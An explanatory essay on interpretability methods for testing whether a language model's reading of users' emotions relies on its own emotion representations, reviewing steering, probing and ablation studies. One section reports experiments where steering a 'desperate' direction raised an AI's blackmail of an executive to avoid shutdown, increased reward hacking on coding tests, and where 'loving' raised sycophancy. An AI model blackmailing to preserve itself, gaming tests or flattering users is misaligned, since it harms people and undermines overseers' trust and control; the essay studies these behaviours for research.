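# Testing whether a language model's reading of users' emotions depends on its own emotion representations

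## The question, and what "the model's own emotion representations" can mean

The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often name the emotion a user is feeling. Suppose a user writes that a scan has found a mass on her pancreas, that the biopsy is on Thursday, and that she hasn't slept. The model answers, "You sound scared," then explains what happens at a biopsy. A researcher recording the model's internal activity notices that a pattern associated with fear was strongly active just before the answer began.

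Given these two facts, the model may have used its own fear representation to recognize the user's fear, but there are other explanations. The pattern could have been active simply because the message is about cancer, without helping to produce the word "scared". It could also have affected only the tone of the reply. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by observation alone, so they intervene by deleting the pattern, adding it, or copying it from one conversation into another.

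An emotion representation is a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) that corresponds to an emotion concept such as fear. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. An emotion attribution is the model's judgement of what emotion a user has. It can be explicit, as in "You sound scared", or implicit, as in a reply that slows down and offers reassurance. The question is whether emotion attribution depends on the model's own emotion representations. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "own" means.

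### The tools, in outline

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Later layers read the stream, at the same token or at earlier ones, to get whatever the early layers have computed about a message, such as that it concerns a biopsy or that the writer is frightened.

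A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. To find a direction for fear, they usually run the model on many texts about frightened people, average the activations, and subtract the average for texts about something else. The fear direction is active at a token when the residual stream there has an unusually large component along it. One direction may not fully capture a concept, and several directions together span a subspace.

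A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to identify a property, such as an emotion, from a model's activations. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports high accuracy from lightweight emotion probes, with a signal that often peaks in the middle layers, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that the signal consolidates there. But a probe can detect emotion information that no later layer uses, and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) warns that probe accuracy alone does not establish that the model relies on the information.

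Ablation means removing a component of the model, or the part of its activations that lies in a chosen direction or subspace, while the model runs. In the biopsy case, the researcher would remove the part of the residual stream that lies along the fear direction and check whether the model still writes "You sound scared."

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, a researcher could add a fear direction while the model responds to a message about renewing a parking permit. The model may tell the user that he sounds scared, or it may only start writing in a nervous style, which is a very different result. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a large effect on style, with three raters agreeing unanimously on which way the emotional tone of the steered text had moved. The researchers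 did not ask the model what anyone else was feeling.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. The researcher runs the model on the biopsy message and on a matched message saying the scan was clear, then copies some activations from the biopsy run into the same place in the clear-scan run. If the model now tells the relieved user that she sounds scared, the copied activations carried the information needed for that answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, notes that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, and that a value from one run may be incompatible with the context of the other.

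### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 study

Much of the current discussion began with *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026. For each of 171 emotion concepts, they assembled short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, and they recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it read them. They then computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting the average activation over the other emotions' stories from the average over that emotion's stories, as Williams (2026) describes in *Do bots feel bad?*. The axis along which the 171 directions differ most has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant each emotion is.

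The directions also activate when nobody has expressed the emotion. In one test, a user asks about taking more Tylenol, and the researchers change only the amount already taken. The Decoder's news article *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that activation of the "afraid" direction rises as the dose goes from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, while activation of the "calm" direction falls.

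This result is harder to interpret than it looks. A user who mentions a huge dose and a sore back hasn't said that he is afraid, and he may well not be. The fear direction could be following the danger, or the alarm an assistant should express in its reply, neither of which is the user's state of mind. In the biopsy exchange, the danger, the user's fear and the proper tone of concern all coincide, so nobody could tell from that exchange alone which one the direction was following.

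Steering changed the model's behavior. In one scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the responsible executive is having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that this rose to 72% with more "desperate" and less "calm", and fell to 0% with the opposite change. The model was an early, unpublished snapshot, and according to The Decoder the released version rarely behaves this way. More "desperate" also increased reward hacking, in which the model games the tests of a programming task instead of solving it, and more "loving" increased sycophancy. Pleasantness alone does not explain the pattern, since, as Williams points out, adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less likely.

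In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) replicated part of this in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They rebuilt the directions and recovered the pleasantness axis with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. They did not steer the models, and they name causal validation as the most direct next step.

None of this shows how Claude reads users. The blackmail experiment measured what the model did to an executive, not what it took the executive or anybody else to feel. Adding the "desperate" direction could push the model towards extreme measures even if that direction plays no part in recognising a desperate user. The published observation closest to the biopsy exchange is that when a user writes "Everything is just terrible right now," the "loving" direction becomes active before the sympathetic reply. The user is presumably not feeling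 loving, so the direction looks like preparation for the assistant's tone, and the observation is only a correlation.

The difference matters in practice. Anthropic proposes monitoring these directions as an early warning of dangerous behaviour, and a developer might go further and weaken the "desperate" direction in a deployed model. This would also make the model worse at noticing desperate people if emotion attribution depends on the same direction, but might not otherwise. We cannot tell from the blackmail figures whether attribution depends on it.

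### Three senses of "own"

In the weakest sense, a model's own emotion representations are whatever emotion concepts it has stored. They are its own in the way that a dictionary's entries are its own. It is nearly trivial that emotion attribution depends on such concepts, because a system that answers "scared" to one message and "bored" to another must contain something that distinguishes the two.

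Stored concepts are also easy to find. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averaged word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that reflect only which words occur together in text, separate sentences about pain from matched sentences about other things. Nobody supposes that a table of word vectors has states of its own. The only interesting question about stored concepts is whether the fear direction a researcher has extracted is the one the model uses.

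In a stronger sense, a representation is the model's own if it is active while the model speaks as the assistant. But this doesn't establish whose emotion it represents. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* finds that the emotion in a user's first message stays detectable in the activations for hundreds of tokens of the model's reply. A fear direction that is active while the model writes "You sound scared" may therefore represent the user's fear. It may also represent a character's fear, since in the Claude study the directions followed characters' emotions while the model was writing a story.

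Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion representations tied more closely to the assistant. They found one set of directions for the emotion of the current speaker and another for the emotion of the other party. Both sets applied whether the speaker was the human or the assistant. The researchers "did not observe significant Human-specific or Assistant-specific representations" (quoted in Williams). Since both parties take turns as the current speaker, a representation does not belong to the assistant just because it is active while the assistant speaks.

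In the strongest sense, the model's own emotion representations are own-state representations, which track the assistant's own situation rather than the user's or a character's. The claim that emotion attribution depends on the model's own representations is substantive only in this sense, where it could easily be false.

The best candidate so far comes from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which extracted a direction for pain from 25 open-weight models and tested the models on 420 short conversations. In some the user insulted the model, rejected its work or threatened it, in others the user was suffering, and the rest were ordinary chat and tasks. On a standardised scale where 0 is the average over all the conversations, the pain direction scored +0.43 for harm aimed at the model, −0.60 for suffering users and −0.35 for ordinary conversations. A fear direction scored higher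 for suffering users (+0.38) than for harm aimed at the model (+0.16).

The pain direction is at its lowest when users suffer. If it represents the model's own state, this counts against the idea that models recognise suffering through their own states, though not decisively, because a later layer could in principle use a value well below average as information. The fear direction, the kind in the biopsy example, tends to be higher when the user is in trouble and lower when the assistant is.

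Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the model's own pain representation from one for whoever is currently speaking, because they read the activations just before the model replies. It is also uncertain what the direction represents. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered a model with a pain direction on neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". At the highest strength, all 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but none of the 160 completions across all directions and strengths contained words for physical pain. Tagliabue and colleagues saw much the same vocabulary and count it as an expression of pain, because their notion of pain includes humiliation and grief. A sceptic would say the direction represents self-reproach. Under either interpretation, the change in the text does not show that the model is reporting a state.

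### Why a concept is not yet an agent's emotion

A representation could pass every test so far without being the model's own emotion in any fuller sense. Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character, to a user, or to the persona it is playing. Similarly, a person can think a friend is upset without being upset, and an actor can keep track of a character's injuries without being in pain.

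Zare thinks steering shows something about a model's emotion representations, but less than it appears to. She uses four conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for treating an internal state as a real representation: it should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. For emotion representations, use has the best support of the four, because altering the representations alters behaviour. But this is a weak sense of use that ignores what an emotion does. Fear in an animal changes appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act in a coordinated way, and nobody has shown that pattern in a model.

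A deflationary reading is also possible, and steering cannot rule it out. A model trained to predict human text will inherit the relations among fear, anger and joy that the text contains. Those concepts influence what the model writes because they help to predict what a person would write next, so on this reading adding "fear" should produce fearful text. Zare holds that evidence of an agent's emotion would have to be structure that tracks the system's own operational history and contingencies, and this structure could not be fully explained by human emotion concepts in the training data. In her example, a later token can contradict a token that describes a low battery, but not the low battery itself. Goldenberg and Gross, writing from psychology, similarly suggest that Sofroniew and colleagues found abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts rather than the states those concepts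 refer to.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results concern emotion concepts and do not show that the model feels anything, but they add that this distinction may not matter much for understanding the model's behaviour. That may be right about blackmail, but it is wrong about emotion attribution, where the distinction is the main issue. A model that recognises a user's fear by applying a general concept of fear is doing ordinary language understanding. It would be stranger if the model did so by consulting a state that tracks its own situation.

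An own-state representation, as defined here, has to track the assistant's situation but, unlike an emotion in Zare's sense, need not matter to the assistant. Another advantage of studying attributions is that they can be checked against a fact, whereas Zare notes that an emotion representation, unlike a belief, has no fact to be accurate about. The user with the biopsy is either scared or not, so a researcher can score the model's answers before and after an intervention.

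### Four possible wirings

At least four different internal mechanisms would produce both an active fear direction and the answer "You sound scared."

In the own-state wiring, the user's message first shifts a representation of the assistant's own situation towards fear, and the model then uses that representation to attribute fear to the user. This corresponds to the simulation theory of emotion recognition, which holds that people recognise an emotion in others partly by re-creating it in themselves. The phrase "depends on the model's own emotion representations" fully applies only to this arrangement.

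In the shared-concept wiring, the model uses a single representation of fear for the user, the assistant and everyone else, and another part of the activations records whose fear it is. The Claude study fits this wiring best, because its emotion directions transferred freely between speakers. Williams suggests that such directions may work more like beliefs about the emotional states of individuals, including the assistant, than like emotions. In this wiring, attributing emotions to users depends on a representation that the model also uses for itself, but only in the sense that both uses draw on the same general concept, without either depending on the other.

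The model might instead have separate emotion representations for the user and the assistant. The present-speaker and other-speaker directions do not show this, because they follow the turn and not the person. In *The Pain Axis*, pain and fear behave in opposite ways, which is suggestive, but they are two different emotions. Clear evidence would show the same emotion represented twice, once for the user and once for the assistant.

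The last possibility is the by-product wiring, in which the emotion representation is active but attribution does not use it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) gives the most developed version, in which models may organise their activations around features of situations, such as how severe the constraints are, what options remain, and whether the consequences are reversible. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction extracted from stories about desperate characters will also pick up the situation of having no way out. Steering with that direction then works to the extent that the emotion and the situation are correlated. Peiris points out that adding the "desperate" direction increased reward hacking in Claude without any visible desperation in the output, which is odd if the direction represents desperation.

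Peiris was writing about misbehaviour, but the same idea applies to reading users' emotions. "Serious illness, result pending" may be enough to produce "You sound scared", with the fear direction also active because such situations and fear so often occur together in text. Training could make the link between situation and reply even more direct. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) raises the possibility that empathetic-sounding replies come from response patterns instilled by alignment training, not from a robust representation of the user's emotional state. A model trained to open every reply to bad medical news with a sympathetic sentence can do so without representing how the particular user feels.

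Real models may well mix these arrangements, and the mixture may differ between fear and grief, or between a user who says "I'm terrified" and one who only mentions that she can't sleep. Distinguishing the arrangements is still useful because each predicts a different pattern of impairment when a researcher intervenes.

### Four standards of evidence

Researchers describe the results of such interventions with a few terms that are easy to misuse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a typical overstatement, in which researchers show that changing some components changes a behaviour, then report that those components are *the* mechanism.

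Necessity means that removing the representation makes attribution worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines it more strictly, as the behaviour disappearing when the component is removed, and names ablation as the test. In practice a behaviour seldom disappears completely, so a drop in accuracy has to be enough. That drop doesn't show why attribution got worse. Deleting the fear direction might stop the model from recognising fear, or it might disrupt its reading of the whole message.

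Sufficiency means that putting the representation in place is enough to change attribution as predicted. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), which studies a different behaviour, follows the common practice of adding directions to test sufficiency and ablating them for complementary evidence of necessity. Patching can test either, but Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two are not symmetric. Copying activations from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that lacks it tests sufficiency, and copying the other way tests necessity. Sufficiency doesn't establish that the model ordinarily works this way. A fear direction that can force the answer "scared" may be one of several routes to that answer, and the model may never use it without intervention.

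An effect is specific if it is larger than that of a comparable disturbance and confined to the predicted task. Any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes, so the choice of comparison matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with a vector that stands for a task and then with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.824 (on a normalised scale), while four comparison vectors ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.544 and a random vector scored 0.175. That comparison alone would suggest the effect was specific, but three vectors with structure of their own scored higher than the task's vector, between 0.612 and 0.665.

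An effect is specific to fear only if the fear direction produces a larger effect than directions for sadness, anger and probably "medical emergency", as well as random directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compared its emotion directions with random ones, so it claims only that the models are sensitive to the emotion directions, not that it has found a uniquely emotional mechanism. Statistical significance doesn't establish specificity. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes an evidence standard for claims of this kind, reports a statistically clear effect in Qwen3-8B that failed the specificity test by one to two orders of magnitude. Even an effect that passes this test doesn't show whether the user's message normally acts through the representation.

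Mediation means that the effect of the user's words on the attribution passes through the representation. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), working on an image classifier, counts mediation as established when both sufficiency and necessity hold. This standard seems slightly too weak for emotion attribution, because a representation could be necessary as a fixed background and sufficient when a researcher forces it, without being what varies between the biopsy message and the clear-scan message. A more direct test is to change the user's words, hold the fear representation at its original value, and measure how much of the change in the model's answer disappears.

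Mediation does not establish whose fear the direction represents. If the whole effect of the biopsy message ran through the fear direction, that would rule out the by-product wiring, but it would be equally consistent with the shared-concept and own-state wirings. It would also be consistent with a representation reserved for the user, unless the researcher had already established whose situation the direction tracks.

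## Finding the representation and telling the model's state from the user's

A researcher has to find a fear representation before she can delete, add or copy it. The usual method is short, but each choice in it affects what the resulting direction represents, so "the fear direction" can refer to rather different things in different studies.

### The extraction recipe

The recipe starts from a difference of average activations, taken at one layer:

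v = m(fear) − m(comparison)

Here m(fear) is the average activation over the frightened texts, and m(comparison) is the average over the comparison texts. A new text's score, called its projection, is how far its activation extends along v.

The raw difference also picks up things that have nothing to do with fear. Frightened stories might simply be longer, or contain more dialogue. So she runs the model on emotionally neutral texts and uses principal component analysis to find the directions u₁ to uₖ along which those texts differ most from one another. She then removes from v whatever lies along them, a step known as denoising:

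v′ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (uₖ·v)uₖ

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and frightened texts averaged (10, 4, 1) while comparison texts averaged (8, 1, 1). The difference, v, would be (2, 3, 0). If neutral texts varied mainly in the first number, because it depends on text length, denoising would set that number in v to zero, leaving (0, 3, 0).

Sofroniew and colleagues kept enough components to explain 50% of the variance in neutral text, and nearly all later studies have used the same threshold. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) had to reconstruct the neutral texts because the original study did not publish them. The original study also did not state how it applied the denoising across layers. van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories. Tagliabue and colleagues took their components from all their control sentences,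 including sentences about fear and anger, so their denoising can remove emotional content as well as general features of text.

Denoising can make a large difference. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan and colleagues extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 3 billion parameters). They used AUROC to measure how well each direction picked out its emotion. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Denoising raised the average AUROC across layers and emotions from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. But at the layers they later used, a single component held over 99% of the variance in neutral text, so the choice of a 50% threshold didn't matter there and denoising removed only that component.

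A good score on new texts doesn't establish what a direction represents. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal proceedings, tested denoised directions for 23 emotions on 40 held-out stories per emotion. The correct emotion's average rank was 3.9, compared with 12 expected by chance. According to the paper, this only verifies that the directions discriminate the concepts used to build them. A separate test on user messages is needed to check whether they also identify fear in a user rather than in a story character.

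### What the comparison texts do to the meaning

The choice of comparison texts probably matters more than any other. Researchers measure how alike two directions are by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Tagliabue and colleagues built their pain direction by subtracting the average of five kinds of control sentence, one of which describes fear, and their fear direction by subtracting only neutral sentences. With these different baselines, pain and fear have an average cosine of +0.12, which makes them look almost unrelated. The cosine was +0.58 when both directions used neutral sentences as the baseline, and +0.08 when both used the pooled controls.

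The models were the same throughout, so the difference comes entirely from the subtraction. For example, if three numbers stand for unpleasantness, pain and threat, pain sentences might average (3, 2, 0) relative to neutral text, and fear sentences (3, 0, 2). The cosine between these averages is 9/13, or 0.69, because both are unpleasant. Subtracting the mean of the fear and neutral sentences, (1.5, 0, 1), from the pain average leaves (1.5, 2, −1), whose cosine with fear is only 0.26. The cosine falls because the subtraction removes half the unpleasantness and leaves the pain direction pointing slightly away from threat.

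A fear direction built against neutral text contains a good deal of general unpleasantness. If a researcher deletes it and the model stops recognising fear in a user awaiting a biopsy, the model may have stopped recognising grief and anger too, in which case "distress" would be a better name for what she deleted. Building the direction against other emotions makes it narrower, but may subtract something the model uses to recognise fear. I don't think either baseline is correct in general, so a study should report both and say which one it used when it intervened.

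Subtraction can also create structure. Khan and colleagues compare each emotion with the average of the other seven. For any model, the eight differences then add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions, and if they are equally long, their average cosine must be −1/7. If joy and sadness point in opposite directions, this is therefore partly a result of the subtraction. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted a neutral average instead, and no model gave a negative cosine for any pair of opposite emotions. The lowest cosine between happy and sad was +0.322. Jeong suspects that the geometry of the activations pushes all the cosines upwards, but the neutral baseline would do so too, because each emotion's direction keeps whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text.

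### Layer and token

Emotion directions are hard to tell apart near either end of the network. In SmolLM2, which has 24 layers, Jeong found that the mean cosine among 20 emotion directions was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. Jeong interprets early activations as mostly reflecting the specific words in the text, and the last ones as reflecting the word the model is about to produce. These figures need a baseline because transformer activations tend to point in similar directions regardless of the text. Plain factual sentences had a mean cosine of 0.808 in SmolLM2 and 0.988 in Gemma-3 1B.

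Choosing the layer where an intervention works best biases the result in its favour. Khan and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers according to how well the directions identified emotions on two datasets, without looking at the sentiment labels they needed for their main test. They averaged the scores over three neighbouring layers and used the lower of the two datasets' scores, so that one lucky score could not determine the choice.

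The choice of token can change what a direction means even more. Averaging over every token of a message gives a direction for what the message is about. Tagliabue and colleagues added "I feel:" to each sentence and read the activation at the colon, where the model is about to name a feeling. A direction found just before an answer could represent a plan to write a word like "fear". Deleting it would then stop the model from saying "You sound scared" without affecting how it had read the user. It is safer to take one reading at the end of the user's message and another at the start of the reply, and to keep the results separate.

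Tagliabue and colleagues also found a subtler problem with using the final token. They tested their pain direction on sentences that describe an injury and then state that it doesn't hurt. On a standardised scale, these sentences scored between about −0.4 and +0.3, below the +0.7 to +0.9 for sentences about felt pain but above every other control. Averaging over all the tokens narrowed the gap to the other controls. The researchers suggest that at the final token the model had only just reached the negation and had not fully integrated it.

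It also matters whether the model writes the emotional text or only reads it. In Jeong's comparison, the mean cosine in SmolLM2 was 0.357 when the model wrote stories and 0.665 when it read passages, and writing gave better separation in all seven comparable cases. However, the comparison uses ten stories but only three passages per emotion, and measures them at different positions. Better separation also may not make a direction more useful for studying emotion attribution, because the model has to read the user's message, and a direction found while it writes may have more to do with producing emotional prose.

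### What a probe can show

Khan and colleagues projected the model's activation for each tweet in the TweetEval dataset onto their eight emotion directions. They trained a probe to predict from these eight scores whether the tweet was positive or negative. For comparison, they also trained probes on random seven-dimensional subspaces and on the full activation.

| Input to the probe | 0.5B model: accuracy | AUROC | 3B model: accuracy | AUROC |
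|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion scores | 88.66% | 0.958 | 90.70% | 0.961 |
| Random subspaces | 53.11% | 0.740 | 54.22% | 0.753 |
| Full activation | 91.70% | 0.974 | 93.46% | 0.982 |

The emotion scores do nearly as well as the whole activation while using far fewer numbers. But the accuracy column overstates their lead over random subspaces. The random subspaces had an AUROC of 0.74 or 0.75, which means they ranked a positive tweet above a negative one about three times in four. On a second dataset of sentences from film reviews, the emotion scores reached 81.88% and 79.13%, and the random subspaces reached about 62 to 63%.

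The success has a geometric explanation, which is that the emotion subspace contains a large part of the sentiment direction. Khan and colleagues also computed a direction for sentiment from positive and negative examples, and found that between 40% and 67% of its squared length lies inside the emotion subspace, depending on model, dataset and denoising. For a random seven-dimensional subspace of the smaller model, which has 896 dimensions, the expected figure is 7/896, or 0.78%. A probe that seems to detect fear in a user's message may therefore only be detecting negative sentiment.

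Denoising can improve alignment without improving probe accuracy. In the smaller model, it raised the cosine between the sentiment direction and a direction for emotional pleasantness from 0.076 to 0.717, but probe accuracy fell slightly, to 87.99%. The classifier could probably already cancel the unwanted component by weighing the eight scores against one another, which is not possible when steering with a single direction.

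A probe can also succeed where the extraction recipe fails. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that a speech model's steering directions for anger, happiness and surprise were highly similar. Yet a probe trained to tell the three emotions apart reached an accuracy of 0.661, where chance is 0.333, so the directions had missed much of the emotion information in the activations. If a researcher deletes such a direction and the model can still attribute emotions to users, she may not have deleted the representation she meant to test.

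A flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, from 2019, address this problem. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, success on them reflects the probe's capacity to memorise, so the researcher looks at how much better the probe does on the real task. A score of 92% on the real labels means much less if the probe scores 85% on arbitrary ones than if it scores 55%. For users' emotions, a researcher could attach arbitrary labels to settings such as hospitals and offices, and check whether the probe learns those as easily as it learns fear and relief.

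None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads, which is why Khan and colleagues went on to ablation.

### Fear without the word "fear"

A probe trained on sentences like "I was terrified" may have learned to detect the word "terrified". Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested for this with 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion through the situation alone. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and across from it are a man's photo and a small urn. The vignettes cover eight emotions, each in three topic areas, with four vignettes per area. Keeman paired them with 96 neutral texts on the same topics and compared them with 80 ordinary texts that contain emotion words. The study used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

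Probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.000 in every model, and reached that level within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Eight-way probes for the specific emotion scored 0.999 or 1.000 when the texts contained emotion words. Without those words, they scored 0.933 and 0.954 in the two 1B models and between 0.981 and 0.989 in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that models detect that a text is emotional with one mechanism, which does not need keywords, and identify the emotion with another, which partly depends on them.

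Probes trained on one kind of text also worked on the other. They scored between 0.809 and 0.943 when trained on texts with emotion words and tested on the vignettes, and between 0.924 and 0.961 in the opposite direction. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the keyword hypothesis, because a detector for the word "terrified" would find nothing in the kitchen scene.

To test whether the probe was only separating vivid texts from plain ones, Keeman wrote 24 neutral narratives that matched the vignettes in length and sensory detail. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, against 0.999 for the vignettes. The prompt could also have influenced the results, because it includes two worked examples containing emotion words before each vignette. Removing the examples barely changed the eight-way score in the one model tested, from 0.934 to 0.938.

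The result is still weaker evidence about users than it first appears. Keeman used fixed word lists to confirm that the vignettes lack emotion words, but such lists miss words like "urn", which can signal sadness without naming it. Training the same probe on averaged word vectors would be a stronger control, but Keeman doesn't report one. Keeman, a psychologist, wrote all the vignettes, and no independent panel confirmed which emotion each conveys. The activations also come from the colon after "Answer", just before the model produces an emotion label, so the eight-way probe may partly be detecting that upcoming label.

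The probe could also rely on topic, for example by learning that bereavement goes with grief. With four vignettes per topic, a random split that holds out one bereavement vignette will usually leave others in the training set. Keeman separately tested whether vignettes about the same emotion resemble each other across topics, and none of the 48 comparisons survived correction for multiple testing. Keeman estimates that the test had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so this result is weak evidence either way.

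Removing the emotion words stops a probe from relying on them, but it leaves the situation as the only cue. If models organise their activations around situations, as Peiris suggests, a probe could pass Keeman's test without detecting emotion. To separate emotion from situation, a researcher needs examples of the same situation with different emotions, such as one user who dreads her biopsy and another who is relieved that it is finally happening.

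### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

Passing all these tests doesn't show whether a direction tracks the model's emotion or the user's, and most studies stop there. Tagliabue and colleagues went further, using 420 conversations in 21 categories of 20. Eleven categories involve harm directed at the model, from gaslighting to threats of shutdown, five involve a suffering user, and five are neutral.

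| Direction | Harm to the model | User suffering | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

Harm to the model scored above user suffering on the pain direction in all 25 models. The sign of a score shows only whether it is above or below the average of the whole pool. More than half of the pool is harm to the model, so neutral conversation will score negative if harm scores high.

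Much of the −0.60 also comes from one category. Users in physical pain, with a migraine or a broken arm, scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories. The other four kinds of suffering average about −0.39, hardly different from neutral conversation. So the pain direction mostly doesn't respond to a user's suffering, and it clearly reverses only for physical pain.

The researchers then checked whether wording could explain the gap between harm to the model and user suffering. They built the same pain direction from four sets of fixed word vectors, which separated pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on held-out sentences. But the word vectors did not reproduce the gap. The language models showed a gap of 1.03, whereas three of the word-vector sets gave gaps between 0.06 and 0.30, and the fourth gave a gap of 0.44 in the opposite direction.

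Grammar could also explain the result, because people insult the model in the second person ("you") and describe their own suffering in the first. To test this, the researchers wrote 60 messages that address the model kindly, with praise, compassion or validation. These averaged −0.03, well below the +0.43 for harm. They were also 0.32 above neutral conversation, about two fifths of the rise that harm produces. Some of the response may therefore come from the model being addressed at all, although two of the neutral categories, philosophical musing and creative requests, scored about as high as the kind messages.

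The most informative control keeps the insult but changes its target, so "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot", said by a user about himself. For anger and insults, the pain score fell from +0.58 to +0.12, and for dismissals of personhood from +0.70 to +0.19. Across the three categories tested, the pain score's rise above neutral conversation shrank by about half, while the fear score fell by only 0.20 to 0.22. The pain direction therefore responds partly to who is being insulted. However, a user who berates himself may also seem to be suffering, which could lower the pain score by itself.

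### Own state or current speaker

Every reading is taken just before the model replies, so the scores so far could equally reflect the model's own pain or the pain of whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues ran several more tests to distinguish the two, and they call these tests initial explorations.

For the most useful one, they rewrote the harm scenarios to apply to anyone, then swapped the roles. In the swapped versions, the assistant insults the user or describes its own suffering, and they took the reading just before the user's reply. With the unswapped conversations, this gives four cases for the pain direction.

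| Who is the target of harm, or suffering | Assistant speaks next | User speaks next |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | +0.45 | −0.52 |
| User | −0.62 | +0.46 |

The high scores lie on the diagonal. If the direction tracked the assistant's own state, the top row would be high and the bottom row low. Averaged over who speaks next, the assistant's row is higher than the user's by less than 0.05, while whether the affected party is also the next speaker makes a difference of about 1.0. The pattern is clear, although these figures are rough because the researchers standardised each condition separately.

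After the swap, the unstandardised gap between harm and suffering shrank to a median of 0.77 of its former size. The gap on random directions shrank more, to 0.64, so the shrinkage isn't particular to pain and doesn't show that the assistant's position is special.

Even "the next speaker's pain" may be too strong an interpretation of the direction, which could instead represent being under attack. Both high scores come from conversations where the last message attacks the person addressed, and both low scores come from conversations where the last speaker describes their own troubles. The person addressed is also always the next to speak, so the tests can't separate these two roles. A conversation among three people could separate them if one person insulted another and the third spoke next.

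The researchers also assigned the next speaker one of nine characters, including Marie Curie, a talking teapot and a masochist. This made little difference, with harm scoring between +0.57 and +0.60 under every identity, which suggests that the direction does not depend on the model speaking as itself. But the models did not reliably adopt the characters. Many of the replies were unclear or garbled, and base models sometimes repeated the identity line. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about whether the direction follows the model, the assistant persona or the character.

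One small result hints at something specific to AI systems. Harms that only an AI could suffer, such as shutdown, scored about 0.09 lower when the model played a human, an animal or an object (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14), and the drop appeared in 16 of 25 models. A model that represents its own state would show such a drop, but the drop is tiny compared with a gap of about 1.0.

In the last test, the user presents each scenario as a line between two characters in a book, so nobody in the conversation is the target. The unstandardised gap shrank to a median of 0.22 of its former size, while the general spread of scores shrank to about half. Together, the tests fit a representation tied to the position of the next speaker, as Tagliabue and colleagues say, but do not establish it. This also agrees with Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that directions in Claude followed the current speaker rather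 than the assistant in particular.

### Whose fear?

For the biopsy exchange, the fear direction matters more than the pain direction. Its score is far above the level for neutral conversation both when the user is suffering (by 1.12) and when somebody mistreats the model (by 0.90).

Calling this direction the model's own fear would therefore be a mistake. If it is most active when somebody else is in trouble, then worse emotion attribution after deleting it does not show that the model uses its own state to read the user's. The deletion may have removed the model's representation of the user's fear, or a general concept of fear that applies to anyone.

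The direction doesn't seem to be specific to the user's fear either. After the role swap, scores on the direction were still 0.33 higher for suffering than for harm, even though the assistant was now the one suffering. When the researchers removed the chat format and assigned characters, scores were 0.05 to 0.25 higher for harm.

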